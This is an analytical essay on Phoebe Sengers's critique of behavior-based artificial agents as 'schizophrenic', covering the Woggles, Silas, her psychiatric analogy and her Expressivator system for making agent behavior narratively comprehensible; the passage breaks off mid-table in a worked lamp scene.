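# Phoebe Sengers's essay "Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents"

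## The essay and the agents it criticizes

In *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents* (2004), the computer scientist and cultural theorist Phoebe Sengers argues that artificial agents act in a fragmented, lifeless way that observers cannot understand. She attributes this to building them from separate parts. An agent is a program or robot meant to act on its own in a physical or virtual environment, and in this essay it is often an animated character. Sengers compares the agents' fragmentation to the way hospital psychiatry, according to its critics, fragments patients, and she proposes that designers build agents whose activity people can follow as a story.

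Sengers received a combined doctorate in computer science and in literary and cultural theory from Carnegie Mellon University in 1998. While there she belonged to the Oz Project, a research group that built interactive characters. In *AI as cultural phenomenon*, a message to the Nettime mailing list, Sengers (1999) wrote that her aim was "to be a computer scientist and a cultural theorist at the same time". By 2002 she was an assistant professor at Cornell University, in both computing and science and technology studies. Her interest in schizophrenia and agents predates her doctorate. Sengers (1996) called schizophrenia "the ego-crisis of the cyborg" in *Fabricated Subjects*, a short piece in the manner of cultural theory.

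### Versions of the essay

The argument first appeared at full length in Sengers's thesis, *Anti-Boxology* (1998), and she then reworked it for several audiences. Sengers (2001) presented the essay, under its present title, as an art paper at SIGGRAPH, the computer graphics conference. A shorter version came out the next year in Leonardo/ISAST's art and technology journal (*Leonardo, Volume 35, Issue 4*). The essay was next published as a chapter in a volume she edited with Michael Mateas, a colleague from the Oz Project, according to the publisher's list of her work (John Benjamins, *Phoebe Sengers*). The essay was last printed in *First Person* (2004), an MIT Press collection on stories and games. The online journal electronic book review, which worked with the press and the book's editors, put much of the collection on the web, including this essay.

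| Year | Form | Where it appeared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Doctoral thesis, *Anti-Boxology* | Carnegie Mellon, report CMU-CS-98-151 | Sengers |
| 2001 | Art paper | SIGGRAPH 2001 | Sengers |
| 2002 | Journal article | *Leonardo* 35(4), pp. 427–431 | Leonardo/ISAST |
| 2003 | Book chapter | *Narrative Intelligence*, chapter 16, pp. 259–278 | John Benjamins |
| 2004 | Book chapter | *First Person*, MIT Press | *First person* |
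| 2004 | Online text | *electronic book review*, 23 June | Sengers |

The *Leonardo* and *First Person* texts differ mainly in how much engineering they contain. For *Leonardo*, Sengers reduced the technical part to a brief account of three properties of narrative and what her system, the Expressivator, does about each. She also changed the order. Socially situated AI, her method of treating an agent's makers, audience and culture as part of its environment, comes before the system in *Leonardo* and after it in *First Person*. The *Leonardo* article ends with lessons for artists, arguing that people with a critical view of technology need not accept or reject it whole, because they can intervene in how it works. The *First Person* text explains the Expressivator one mechanism at a time, follows a single scene through it, and keeps more of the psychiatric material. Readers who want to know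 how the system works will need that version or the thesis.

### Two ways to divide an agent

Anyone programming an artificial animal has to decide what its parts are and how to connect them. Classical AI, the older approach, divides an agent into mental functions such as vision, language and planning, which researchers build separately and then join. Sengers gives the example of Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Shakey always followed the same sequence of sensing its surroundings, modeling them internally, deciding what to do, and doing it. Even in an environment carefully prepared by its engineers, one cycle could take more than an hour, so the robot would struggle to react if anything moved in the meantime.

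Integration was a bigger problem than speed. Specialists who work separately tend to make different assumptions about what the other parts will do, so the parts do not fit together when they are combined. Sengers calls this failure *underintegration*. In a classical agent, it occurs between functions. The agent may speak a word that it cannot understand, or visibly register an object that then has no effect on its behavior.

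During the 1980s a smaller group of researchers broke with this tradition. Sengers calls their approaches *alternative AI*, which defines an agent by its interaction with its environment. The most important of these approaches for the essay is behavior-based AI. It divides an agent into behaviors, such as foraging or sleeping, and gives each one its own link from sensing to action. Each behavior therefore contains whatever perception and decision-making its activity requires. A behavior-based robot has modules for following walls and recharging its batteries, whereas a classical robot might have modules for modeling and planning.

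The roboticist Rodney Brooks was among the first to argue for this division, and probably the most vocal. He thought nobody knew enough about how agents work to identify the right mental functions, so a laboratory could spend years perfecting a module and then have to discard it. He proposed starting from the robot's observable behavior and building it up in layers. The designer first gets the simplest behavior, such as avoiding objects, working on a real robot, then adds a second, perhaps wandering, on top. All the layers run continuously. A higher layer can take over by blocking a lower one's output or feeding it false input. Otherwise the layers interact little, and they coordinate mostly by sensing what the others have already done in the world.

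Building an agent in layers is practical because the designer has a complete, if limited, creature as soon as the first layer works, and each later behavior is a separate, manageable job. Brooks's robot insects had very little intelligence by the standards of classical AI, but they could walk quickly around an ordinary office.

### Action selection

With Brooks's layers, the designer must decide in advance which behaviors override which others. Pattie Maes, another behavior-based researcher, objected that no designer of a reasonably complex agent can foresee every combination of events. She wanted the agent to make some of these decisions itself while running. The general task is called *action selection*, which means continually choosing the behavior that best suits the agent's current situation.

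Bruce Blumberg's virtual dog, Silas, is a clear example of the agents Sengers criticizes. Blumberg borrowed from ethology, the study of animal behavior. He tied each of the dog's behaviors to a drive such as hunger or fatigue, and grouped together alternative ways of satisfying the same drive.

1. Each behavior monitors the environment for conditions under which it might be appropriate.
2. A behavior whose conditions hold calculates a value for its own appropriateness. The value reflects the circumstances, and also considerations such as the need to keep a steady focus of attention.
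3. The behavior with the highest value gets control of the body. The losing behaviors may suggest actions, which the winner can take up or ignore.
4. The comparison then starts again.

Suppose that fetching a ball has a value of 0.60 and begging a value of 0.58, so the dog fetches. Somebody produces food, the value of begging rises to 0.62, and at the next step the dog begs. Nothing in the procedure requires it to look up at the food first or hesitate over the ball. A designer can add a bonus of, say, 0.10 to whichever behavior is already running. The dog will then keep fetching through small changes like this one, but also through some changes that should interrupt it. Adjusting the bonus changes how often the dog switches behaviors, but does not show a viewer why it switched.

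Sengers reports that Silas's individual behaviors are coherent and that a viewer can usually tell which one the dog is performing. This makes the jumps between behaviors more noticeable. Because nothing connects one activity to the next, the dog appears either to act at random or to respond mechanically to whatever is in front of it.

### Too many behaviors

Brooks had recognized the general difficulty himself. His 1990 paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess" listed building an agent that could integrate many behaviors as one of the field's challenges, where "many" meant more than a dozen. That is a low number for a method that aimed at lifelike creatures, and Sengers takes it as a sign that the difficulty is built into the approach. Programmers can make single behaviors that are robust and expressive, and they can manage the interactions among a few by hand, but the agent's overall activity gradually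 loses coherence as the number of behaviors grows.

Part of the difficulty of combining behaviors is the number of pairs that might interfere with each other, which rises from ten with five behaviors to seventy-eight with thirteen. The designer has built each behavior as a closed unit that communicates as little as possible with the others, so the program has no natural place to handle the interference. Sengers argues that behaviors are hard to combine because of the same independence that makes them easy to build.

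Sengers connects the technical problem with a broader unease, which she again finds in Brooks. In "From Earwigs to Humans" (1997), he wondered whether every existing approach to building intelligent systems was mistaken, since animals behave in a lifelike way that his robots never did. "Perhaps we are currently missing the juice of life", he wrote. (The notes to the *Leonardo* article mistakenly credit the passage to the 1990 paper; the thesis and the *First Person* text have the right source.) Sengers's own answer is that the missing juice is narrative. Brooks, in a string of sentences beginning with "perhaps", suggested that some organizing principle of biological systems might be missing. His passage is evidence that something was wrong, but it doesn't particularly support her diagnosis.

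Sengers's best evidence comes from a system she helped to build. Her evidence about other systems is uneven, as she partly concedes in the thesis. Philip Agre and David Chapman, who built an agent called Pengi that chooses its action afresh at every step, admitted that it regularly did "silly things" in situations for which they had not yet wired it. Sengers is more cautious about Maes's system, which she writes is difficult to judge without seeing it run. She relies instead on characters that Bradley Rhodes made with a descendant of the system. These moved abruptly and woodenly from one behavior to the next, but she allows that this may only reflect the limits of a master's project.

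### The Woggles

In 1992 thirteen researchers, including members of the Oz Project, made *The Edge of Intention*, a virtual world with small, emotional creatures called Woggles that interacted with each other and the user. They programmed the Woggles in Hap, a behavior-based language for animated characters that Bryan Loyall and Joseph Bates had developed at Carnegie Mellon. Sengers later built the Expressivator as an extension of Hap.

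An author working in Hap first gives a character goals, such as dancing. For each goal, the author writes one or more behaviors suited to different situations and to the character's personality. A behavior consists of physical actions, such as a jump, and further goals that need their own behaviors. The author also attaches conditions to a behavior, which ends itself when it is no longer appropriate. Since a character can pursue several goals at once, Hap ranks them by priority, and the author can mark two goals as conflicting so that they never run at the same time.

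Hap characters were meant to be believable in the way a film character can be. They had to show a definite personality and do nothing so wrong that the audience stopped taking them for living beings, but they did not have to be especially clever. The Woggles' failure therefore did not come from their makers' indifference to the audience.

The group began with high-level behaviors: sleeping, dancing, playing follow-the-leader, moping and fighting. Each was fairly easy to write, even with a good deal of variation and emotional expression, and Sengers remembers each as a pleasure to watch on its own. She calls combining them "a nightmare" and lists four kinds of breakdown.

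- A Woggle would do two things at once that made no sense together, such as fighting and sleeping. The group's name for the result was "emergent nightmares".
- A Woggle would begin a new behavior with its body still in the state that the old one had left. One that had been asleep when something startled it might go through several later activities with its eyes shut.
- A Woggle would change behaviors so quickly that nobody could make out what it was doing, or else it would stay with one behavior when it plainly ought to change, and seem clueless.
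- A Woggle would get caught in a loop between two behaviors, and go back and forth until something in the environment changed drastically.

With a deadline approaching, the group patched the system. They allowed each Woggle only one high-level behavior at a time. At every switch they reset the most important features of its body, so that it opened its eyes, stopped trembling and stood up straight. They expressed personality by varying how likely each Woggle was to take up a particular behavior in suitable circumstances. Sengers writes that these measures clearly helped, but all the problems still recurred regularly when the system ran. The first two repairs deal directly with the sleeping fighter and the closed eyes, but they don't address how long a Woggle should stay with an activity or what should make it leave.

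Loyall believed that many of the problems came from a bug in how Hap handled conflicts between goals. If he was right, the Woggles are weaker evidence than they seem, since a programming error does not discredit a whole method of design. Sengers replies in a footnote that the bug may have contributed, but that designers who later worked with a corrected version still had substantial problems. She cites the thesis of Scott Neal Reilly, another member of the Oz Project, and her own later work.

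The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A faulty conflict mechanism could well let a creature fight and sleep at the same time, because the mechanism was meant to prevent such combinations. It would less easily explain why a Woggle that had properly finished sleeping still had its eyes closed. But the footnote does not identify which of the four breakdowns disappeared once the bug was fixed and which remained, and one of its two witnesses is Sengers herself.

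### Schizophrenia as a technical term

Sengers calls the fault *schizophrenia*. She admits to some trepidation about the word but keeps it because she thinks the comparison with psychiatry will clarify the engineering. Her technical term is separate from the psychiatric diagnosis and means the incoherent overall activity that results when an agent's behaviors are underintegrated. Shakey's problems therefore fall outside the definition, because they arose between mental functions and Shakey had no behaviors in this sense.

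The cause lies in the design, but Sengers's definition also includes two visible signs. The agent may switch abruptly and mechanically from one high-level behavior to another, as Silas did, or it may incoherently mix actions from different behaviors, like a Woggle that fights in its sleep.

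## The comparison with schizophrenia and psychiatric institutions

Sengers's comparison with psychiatry goes from the experience of patients to the design of agents in five steps.

1. Some people with schizophrenia feel that they are machines.
2. Their speech and actions can seem to come from several separate parts instead of one person.
3. Psychiatric hospitals strengthen these feelings by treating a patient as a collection of symptoms.
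4. AI designers divide agents into behaviors in much the same way, and the agents become incoherent.
5. Some psychiatrists found patients easier to understand when they interpreted them as whole people in the context of their lives, so designers should take a similar approach to agents.

### From patients to agents

In 1889 the French psychologist Pierre Janet described the feeling of being an automaton, which Sengers calls one of the more baffling symptoms of schizophrenia. She gives the example of an anonymous patient quoted by the literary theorist Avital Ronell: "everything is mechanical in me and is done unconsciously". The Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing also wrote of patients who experienced themselves as things, or feared that they would. This experience is called *depersonalization*, a word that also covers treatment that reduces a person to a thing. The evidence Sengers presents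 is thin. Janet's description came about twenty years before Eugen Bleuler introduced the word "schizophrenia", so his patients were connected with the diagnosis only later, and the quotation comes secondhand from one person.

Sengers relies on Laing's *The Divided Self* (1960) for the idea of separate parts, using his account of a patient he calls Julie. Laing wrote that listening to Julie was like "doing group psychotherapy with the one patient". Her intonation, gestures and manner changed from moment to moment, but he began to recognize fragments that belonged together because they shared a vocabulary or a set of mannerisms. He suggested that several "quasi-autonomous partial systems" were trying to speak through the same mouth. Each had its own center of awareness, a very limited memory and its own drives, and Julie would refer to them as "he", "she" or "you". Sengers finds these systems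 eerily similar to an agent's self-contained behaviors.

Sengers adds that the partial systems are not separate people, as they would be in multiple personality. Laing proposed them to make Julie's speech easier to understand, since nobody could observe her experience directly. This weakens the comparison somewhat, because an agent's behaviors are code that anyone can inspect, whereas Julie's partial systems are her psychiatrist's hypothesis.

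The case against hospitals comes largely from the sociologist Erving Goffman. In *Asylums* (1961) he studied total institutions, such as mental hospitals and prisons, which cut people off from society and control every part of their lives. On admission, staff replace a newcomer's possessions with standard ones, and the newcomer may even lose the use of their full name. Goffman compared this to "programming", because it turns a person into an object that the administration can process by routine.

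According to Sengers, mental hospitals go further than other total institutions because the staff treat everything a patient does as a possible symptom. If a patient complains about the ward, the staff may take the complaint as evidence about the illness and never consider whether it is justified. Sengers calls hospital psychiatry that observes patients from outside in this way *institutional psychiatry*. Susan Baur, who wrote about patients on long-stay wards, compared its picture of a patient to a manikin that a team of specialists has assembled from parts.

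Laing himself objected to the technical terms of psychiatry. He argued that they split patients up in words, much as the patients already feel split in themselves, and that a psychiatrist who starts with those terms must then struggle to put the pieces back together. He also denied that clinical detachment gives a neutral view, because keeping a patient at a distance is itself a way of relating to the patient and affects how the patient behaves.

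These accounts don't show that hospitals make the feeling of being a machine worse. Goffman described how institutions treat all kinds of inmates, and Laing pointed out a resemblance between a vocabulary and an illness. Sengers cites no comparison between patients who received the treatment and similar patients who did not, which would be needed to show that the treatment itself does harm.

Sengers sees the same conceptual splitting in AI. A patient's chart may list hallucinations and withdrawal without connecting them, just as an artificial dog's program contains fetching and begging as two self-contained units.

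The alternative comes from antipsychiatry, the movement of the 1960s and 1970s in which Laing and others opposed mainstream psychiatry and tried to understand patients' experience as meaningful. Sengers illustrates it with two descriptions of the same patient by Laing and his colleague Aaron Esterson. In clinical terms, the patient had auditory hallucinations, was depersonalized, and showed signs of catatonia and autistic withdrawal. She herself felt like a machine, had no sense that her motives and intentions belonged together, and thought she had to move and speak with scrupulous correctness.

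The descriptions come from *Sanity, Madness and the Family*, in which Laing and Esterson presented eleven case studies of patients whose behavior had seemed incomprehensible or even frightening. They tried to understand it by looking at each patient's family life. One patient had the delusion that other people were controlling her thoughts. Laing and Esterson found that her parents undermined every expression of independent thought and told her they knew what she was thinking better than she did. Knowing this, a listener could see what her delusion might be about.

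Sengers concludes that designers who focus on an agent's separate units will end up with a fragmented agent, but may avoid this by considering how someone will interpret the whole. She treats this idea as only a starting point, and uses narrative psychology to make it specific enough to implement.

### The theory before the essay

Sengers argued in *Breakdown* (1994) that a psychiatric institution mechanizes its patients and reduces each of them to a sign. She expanded the argument in *Madness and Automation* (1995), drawing on a hospital stay, and later applied it to agents.

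Both pieces use the French theorists Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's idea of a social machine, a system of rules and habits that takes people in and processes them. Such a machine does not have to be coherent, and its contradictions may even help it run. A mental hospital, for example, is officially a place of treatment but also keeps some people in custody. Sengers argues that the restrictions of custody wear patients down until they fit the role the hospital has prepared for them.

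The hospital can control patients only as far as it has mechanized them, and it never mechanizes them completely. Patients learn what the doctors are looking for and perform it, which gives them some freedom that the institution can't see. Sengers also rejected the view that "insane" is just a label for people who break social norms. That view leaves out people who seek treatment because they are miserable or can't concentrate.

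*Wallowing in the Quagmire of Language*, another early paper by Sengers, links psychiatry and AI more directly. It discusses PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote in the early 1970s to simulate a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real hospital patient, and rated how paranoid each seemed. They learned only afterwards that they might have been talking to a computer. When asked whether each interview had been with a program, they did no better than chance.

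PARRY was very simple. It classified the doctor's words by superficial features, checked a few variables such as anger, fear and mistrust, and printed a sentence prewritten by the programmer. One judge thought an evasive answer felt definitely paranoid, but PARRY had given it because the question was too long for PARRY to process. Sengers attributed the program's success partly to such accidents and to the psychiatrists' habit of treating patients as symbols. More sophisticated tests did distinguish PARRY's speech from that of real patients, and suggested that PARRY's was closer to what psychiatrists expected of a paranoid person. PARRY is better evidence of a link between psychiatry and AI than anything in the later essay, because the same observers judged both a patient and a program. But this evidence concerns how people judge agents, and doesn't explain why agents become incoherent.

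By 1996 Sengers was claiming that the incoherence of agents had a cause outside AI. In "Fabricated Subjects", Sengers traced it to a method of analysis that AI shares with industry. A researcher chooses something to reproduce, lists a finite number of its properties, and writes a procedure for each one. The researcher then joins the procedures and assumes they will reproduce the original. Sengers found the same method in Karl Marx's account of the factory, where work is divided into phases and machines carry out each phase and connect them.

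Sengers turned to the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács to explain the effect on people. He used *reification* to mean that a relation between people comes to look like a thing. His example was Taylorism, the system of management in which Frederick Taylor and his followers studied workers' movements and prescribed the most efficient ones. Lukács argued that this detaches one faculty from the worker's whole personality and turns it into a commodity. In Sengers's view, AI researchers do the same when they pick out a few faculties or behaviors, perfect each separately and mistake the result for a whole mind.

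At this stage she called both classical and behavior-based agents schizophrenic, whereas her later technical definition covers only behavior-based agents. She credited behavior-based researchers with no longer requiring agents to be perfectly rational. But they still wanted objective results, so they left themselves and their audience out of the agent's environment. Deleuze and Guattari had described schizophrenia as both a wall and the act of breaking through it. Sengers wrote that the behavior-based researchers had reached the wall and stopped. The paper ends with a first version of the principles of socially situated AI.

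### Atomization

In the second chapter of the thesis, Sengers distinguishes four senses of "schizophrenia" and matches each with a problem or an idea in AI.

| Sense of "schizophrenia" | Where it comes from | What it matches in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent thought and emotion | Psychiatry, following Bleuler | Behaviors that do not fit together |
| A diagnosis that is itself hard to define | Disputes over classification | The difficulty of dividing activity into clear categories |
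| A model of human consciousness in general | Antipsychiatry and cultural theory | The idea of a mind without a central, unified self |
| The result of dividing people into functions | Critics of industrial society | The division of an agent into behaviors |

The first sense is closest to her technical term, but she calls it the most inaccurate of her uses. To show how unstable the diagnosis is, she cites a study of 68 patients who met the criteria in the second edition of the American diagnostic manual. Only 35 of them met the third edition's criteria.

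Sengers calls the cause of incoherence *atomization*, which means splitting something continuous and hard to define into fairly well-defined, independent parts. She took the word from neurology, where it referred to attempts to match each small region of the brain with one behavior. Her explanation of how atomization affects agents is the strongest part of the argument, and it does not depend on psychiatry.

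A designer building an artificial dog watches or imagines a real one and picks out behaviors such as eating, sleeping and playing fetch. These categories are the designer's interpretation. A living dog falls asleep gradually and does many things that fit no category, but the artificial dog can do only what the designer has put into one of its behaviors. This explains both visible signs of schizophrenia in agents. They jump abruptly from one behavior to the next because the designer has built nothing in between, and they mix behaviors incoherently because each action has a reason only within its own behavior.

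Sengers concludes that atomization inevitably makes agents incoherent. She also thinks programmers can't give it up, because nobody could understand or debug a large program in which every part depended on every other. Bryan Loyall had proposed designing all of an agent's parts together, but after working on the Woggles, Sengers considered this impractical for complex agents. "Inevitably" is too strong, because she shows only that separately designed behaviors will be badly connected unless somebody designs the connections too. A designer can do that and still keep the behaviors separate, as Sengers did in the Expressivator.

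In the third chapter, Sengers extends the comparison to factories, hospitals and modern science as a whole. She warns technical readers that the reasoning is largely metaphorical, and that she is "selling, not an argument, but a particular and rich way of seeing".

For the *First Person* text, Sengers kept the discussion of the hospital but cut nearly all of the discussion of the factory. She removed Marx, Lukács, and Deleuze and Guattari, along with the four senses of schizophrenia and the detailed account of atomization, and she mentions Taylorism only in one passing comparison. These cuts make the essay easier to follow, but they also remove most of the reasons for believing that the problems in hospitals and AI have the same cause.

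### Likeness and cause

The claims about patients and hospitals imply nothing about agents unless Sengers adds the premise that anything becomes incoherent when people divide it up and deal with the parts separately. As a general rule, this premise is false. Factories divide up work and produce cars that run, and programmers build reliable software out of modules. Sengers herself counts atomization as a success in computer science in her thesis.

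The argument would be stronger if AI researchers had learned their methods from industry, since the similar faults would then have a common origin. Sengers offers some evidence for this by citing the historian Michael Mahoney, who observed that software engineers argue about how to apply Taylor's principles but assume the principles are right. But she doesn't trace any influence from Taylor to Rodney Brooks or Pattie Maes. A simpler explanation is that people divide up whatever is too complicated to handle whole. Sengers notes that scholars in the humanities do this too, with literary periods, genres and social classes.

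The later essay retains a brief claim about cause. Sengers writes that AI and psychiatric institutions both take an "objective" view of living beings, meaning that both remove living beings from their social context and reduce them to data. That may be a fair description of both, but it doesn't show that the reduction makes agents incoherent in the way it supposedly harms patients.

A patient also differs from an agent because she is more than the list of symptoms a hospital uses to describe her. In *Madness and Automation*, Sengers insists that there is always more to a patient than the institution can see. An agent's mind, by contrast, consists entirely of its behaviors and the rules for choosing between them.

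The remedies therefore have to differ. Laing and Esterson learned about the parents of a patient who believed that others controlled her thoughts, and this let them understand more without changing the patient herself. Somebody who learned more about Bruce Blumberg's virtual dog Silas would know why it had stopped fetching and started begging, but the switch would look just as abrupt. Sengers has to alter the agent itself so that people can interpret it, and antipsychiatry contains no instructions for doing that.

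Sengers still found the comparison useful. She writes that, in retrospect, considering agents in their social context was the key to the problem, because it led her to see incoherence as a difficulty of communication. Researchers working on action selection had mostly looked for the fault inside the agent.

### Laing's claims and the use of the diagnosis

Laing and his colleagues claimed that a patient's strange statements may make sense to somebody who knows the patient's circumstances, and their case studies can illustrate this well. They also claimed that schizophrenia is a response to an unbearable situation, often in the family. Case studies of eleven families that each include a patient can't establish that, because they don't show how many other families behave the same way without anyone becoming ill.

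In the thesis, Sengers concluded that schizophrenia is probably not just a social label. She reported that it is more common among the relatives of people with the diagnosis, even when they grow up apart, which points to inheritance. She also reported that often only one of two identical twins has it, so genes cannot be the whole explanation. Mainstream psychiatrists today hold broadly the same view. They explain the illness by a combination of inherited and environmental risks, and do not hold that parents cause it by how they treat their children.

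She also noted that understanding a delusion does not take it away or cure the patient. Antipsychiatry, she added, had lost credibility in the 1980s, when its attacks on institutions became a pretext for closing American mental hospitals and many former patients ended up on the streets with little or no treatment. Sengers pointed out that antipsychiatrists had never proposed simply turning everyone out. The *First Person* text includes Laing's criticisms but none of these reservations, so readers are not told how the criticisms had fared.

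The technical argument does not depend on Laing's account of families, because viewers would find Silas's jumps just as confusing if schizophrenia were entirely genetic. But without that account, Sengers would have less support for her broader claim that interpretation reveals something about people that scientific analysis necessarily leaves out.

The word "schizophrenic" is also open to objection. People with schizophrenia already face the popular belief that they have split personalities, and calling a badly integrated program schizophrenic also uses their illness as a name for incoherence. This is awkward for Sengers because she criticizes psychiatrists for reducing a person to a few signs, and her technical term reduces the illness to one. The term may also encourage readers to think of patients as faulty machines, which some patients fear they are.

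Sengers anticipated part of this. In the essay she concedes that schizophrenia is "a loaded term" and says that artificial systems presumably don't care about being fragmented, whereas patients find it intensely painful. In her thesis she adds that she doesn't mean to make light of that suffering or to suggest treatments. She used the word with some care but did not show that she needed it, since "underintegration", which she also uses, describes the engineering fault without involving patients.

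Sengers suggests that engineers who doubt the cultural theory altogether treat it as a heuristic, which may be worth trying whether or not they believe the reasoning behind it. She writes that if their agents are incoherent, "perhaps you need to put them in their sociocultural context". This is reasonable, since a doubtful analogy can still lead to a good design. But an engineer who uses the theory only as a heuristic has no reason to take a successful agent as evidence that Sengers is right about psychiatry.

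## Narrative as a design goal

An engineer who accepts the advice to put agents in context still doesn't know what to program. To make the advice specific, Sengers turned to narrative psychology, the study of how people make sense of purposeful behavior by arranging it into stories. The psychologist Jerome Bruner developed the field in two books and in *The Narrative Construction of Reality* (1991), an article listing ten properties of narrative.

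According to narrative psychology, people explain objects through rules of cause and effect, but explain each other's behavior through stories. To understand a toaster, they take it apart and work out what each piece does. They make sense of a neighbor through a story about what the neighbor wants and how the latest thing they did fits with the rest of their character.

Agents need both kinds of explanation. Designers have to think in terms of parts and rules, because a program consists of them. Viewers look for a story, so they try to relate each behavior to the one before it, even though the designer wrote each behavior separately.

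Sengers concludes that the basic fault is not fragmentation itself but that fragmented agents give their viewers too little to make a story from. An agent's internal parts can therefore stay separate, as long as its visible activity includes cues to what it has noticed and why it is changing course.

In her thesis, Sengers first asks how an agent can be coherent, then how it can appear coherent, and finally how a designer can help viewers construct a coherent interpretation of it. A designer could succeed at the last task without making the agent any better at choosing behaviors. In *Designing Comprehensible Agents*, Sengers (1999) contrasts her approach of making comprehensibility a requirement from the start with the usual practice of adding an explanation system to a finished agent, which often gave disappointing results.

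Bruner's theory is disputed. Hyvärinen notes in *"Life as Narrative" Revisited* that the philosopher Galen Strawson targeted Bruner, among others, in his 2004 criticism of narrativity. Strawson mainly denied that everyone experiences their own life as a story. Sengers needs only the weaker claim that people look for reasons and connections when they watch a creature. But a viewer can understand a dog running to its bowl by supposing that it is hungry and expects food, which is hardly a story. Agents that show their reasons might be easier to understand even if Bruner were wrong about narrative.

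### Smooth but still puzzling

The best support for this redefinition is a failed experiment. Sengers first assumed that the problem was abrupt changes between behaviors, so she wrote transitions that blended one behavior into the next. She tested them on the Patient, a discarded lamp bullied by an agent called the Overseer in a virtual junkyard called the Industrial Graveyard. In one transition, the Patient had to stop watching the Overseer and start looking around the junkyard, so Sengers mixed the two kinds of glance and gradually changed the proportions.

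The lamp agent had gone from randomly jumping between behaviors to "randomly morphing" between them. This hid where one behavior ended and the other began, but an observer could not have said why the lamp was looking at anything.

Sengers then studied *Luxo, Jr.* (1986), John Lasseter's short computer-animated film about two lamps, as if a behavior-based program had produced it. She also asked a professional animator, Steve Curcuru, for his own analysis. He found that a lamp typically does something, pauses, and then does something different, so the audience assumes that it has thought and changed its mind. The pause draws attention to the change in behavior, which Sengers had been trying to hide.

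Bruce Blumberg's dog Silas changes behavior abruptly and without explanation, so it can't show which of these confuses people. The blended glances were no longer abrupt but were still confusing. Sengers was judging her own animation, but the result went against what she had expected when she built it.

### Signs and signifiers

The essay uses three properties from Bruner's list and matches each to a mechanism in the Expressivator, Sengers's extension of the agent language Hap. One property is that an event's meaning depends on its context and on who is interpreting it. In most behavior-based agents, a behavior's meaning is fixed by its name in the code. The makers of the Woggles had relied on these names without noticing. Because they knew the code by heart, they could see that a small, flat Woggle was moping, but other people could not.

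With the Expressivator, the designer divides the agent according to what the audience should understand. The smallest unit is a *sign*, a few physical movements that viewers will probably interpret in a particular way. Signs and movements make up low-level *signifiers*, such as hitting the head on the ground, and these make up high-level signifiers, such as an episode of headbanging. The same movement can serve as different signs. For example, the lamp's jump is a step when it is walking but hopping around when it is headbanging.

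A signifier is a behavior that the designer has to make visible. A Woggle could watch for insults just by running a check for nearby rivals, but no viewer would see it. To turn this into a signifier, the designer would have the Woggle glance around now and then and grow nervous when a frequent insulter approached.

The program also records what the audience has probably seen. Viewers take time to recognize a behavior, so the program builds this record in stages instead of listing the behaviors that are running. The lamp, for example, has to hit its head several times before anyone realizes what it is doing.

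1. After the agent has made the movements for a sign, the program stores the sign's label, any details and the time.
2. Once the right signs are in memory, the program adds the low-level signifier that they express.
3. Once the right low-level signifiers are in memory, it adds the high-level one.

Other behaviors can check this record before they act. For example, if the lamp has recently hidden from the Overseer, it can peer at the Overseer cautiously instead of walking straight up. But the record contains only what the designer expects viewers to understand, since the program cannot detect what they have actually understood. If a viewer mistakes a sigh for a cough, the record will be wrong, and later behavior may rely on that error. Sengers also fixes the intended meanings in advance, and she admits that this makes the narrative prepackaged.

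Sengers put communication with the viewer ahead of psychological realism when she programmed the Patient's fear. In an early version, fear rose whenever the Overseer came near, even if the lamp did not visibly react, so its later fearful behavior seemed to come from nowhere. To keep the viewer informed, Sengers changed the program so that fear rose when the lamp visibly reacted. She calls this psychologically dubious because it makes fear an effect of fearful behavior.

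### Transitions

Actions in a narrative also have reasons, and people want to know them. An ordinary action-selection program makes these reasons hard to show, because the winning behavior has no information about what it replaced or why it won.

The Expressivator uses *transitions*, short behaviors that show the audience why the agent is changing from one activity to another. Each transition has two parts. A *trigger* runs in the background and checks what the agent is doing and sensing. For example, if the lamp is exploring and the Overseer approaches, the trigger stores a note in memory with the behavior to end, the behavior to start and a reason, such as "afraid_of_overseer". A *daemon* waits for notes with that reason, chooses how to express it and carries out the change.

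Keeping the parts separate lets the designer express one reason in several ways. The frightened lamp, for example, usually whirls around to face the Overseer and cowers. When its light is out, it cannot see, so it turns about frantically, trying to find the Overseer.

Writing transitions also revealed gaps in the design. Sengers often wanted the Patient to change behavior but realized she had no idea why it should. She had to think of a reason before she could program the change, and she found that doing so always improved the design.

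### Metalevel controls

Stories also connect events over time, so that early events affect later ones. Behaviors that run independently can't easily do this. The Expressivator therefore gives behaviors *metalevel controls*, which let them sense and change one another. A behavior can detect which others are running or have run recently. It can delete them, start new ones, and add parts to a behavior or move parts between behaviors. It can also change the variables that affect how another behavior runs, or stop that behavior from moving the agent's body.

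Transitions depend on these controls. When the Overseer strikes the Patient on the head, the transition stops the other behaviors from controlling the body, so the lamp collapses. But it lets the lamp's fear of the Overseer continue to develop. The transition then starts the behavior for being switched off.

Sengers acknowledges that metalevel controls break the behavior-based rule that behaviors should interact as little as possible. She replies that other designers had already made exceptions, as Blumberg did when he let losing behaviors suggest actions to the winner. In *Principled generation of expressive behavior in an interactive exhibit*, presented at a workshop on agents and emotion, Petta (1999) included a slide about the Expressivator that listed reduced modularity as the drawback of an extension "aimed at quality rather than correctness". Modularity is reduced because a designer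 who adds an activity must now consider how it relates to the existing ones.

In return, the programmer gets much more control. Sengers wrote the Overseer in plain Hap and spent many days trying to make its few simple behaviors happen at the right times. Interrupted behaviors would start again long after they had stopped being relevant. She gave up and let the Overseer use the metalevel control that deletes behaviors. This is good evidence that the controls make agents easier to program, though it comes from the person who designed them. It is not evidence for narrative psychology, since deleting an obsolete behavior would be useful even if nobody were watching.

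### The lamp and the schedule

Sengers works through a scene from the Industrial Graveyard that is meant to show that the Patient, a lamp, has no control over its own day. The Patient notices a schedule of activities on the fence and goes over to read it. The Overseer follows, sets the time to 10:00, the hour for exercise, and makes the Patient exercise.

Without a transition, the Patient reads until it senses the Overseer and then instantly starts exercising. This is excellent action selection, because the lamp chooses the right behavior without delay. But a viewer sees only that the lamp has stopped reading and begun to bob up and down, with nothing to connect the exercise to the Overseer, the clock or the schedule.

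With a transition, the Patient makes several extra gestures.

| What the Patient does | What it tells the viewer |
|---|---|
| Glances at the Overseer and goes back to reading | It has not yet taken in who is behind it |
| Starts, and quickly looks back | It has now noticed the Overseer, so whatever it does next is a response |
| Looks at the clock and then at the schedule | It is finding out what it is supposed to be doing |
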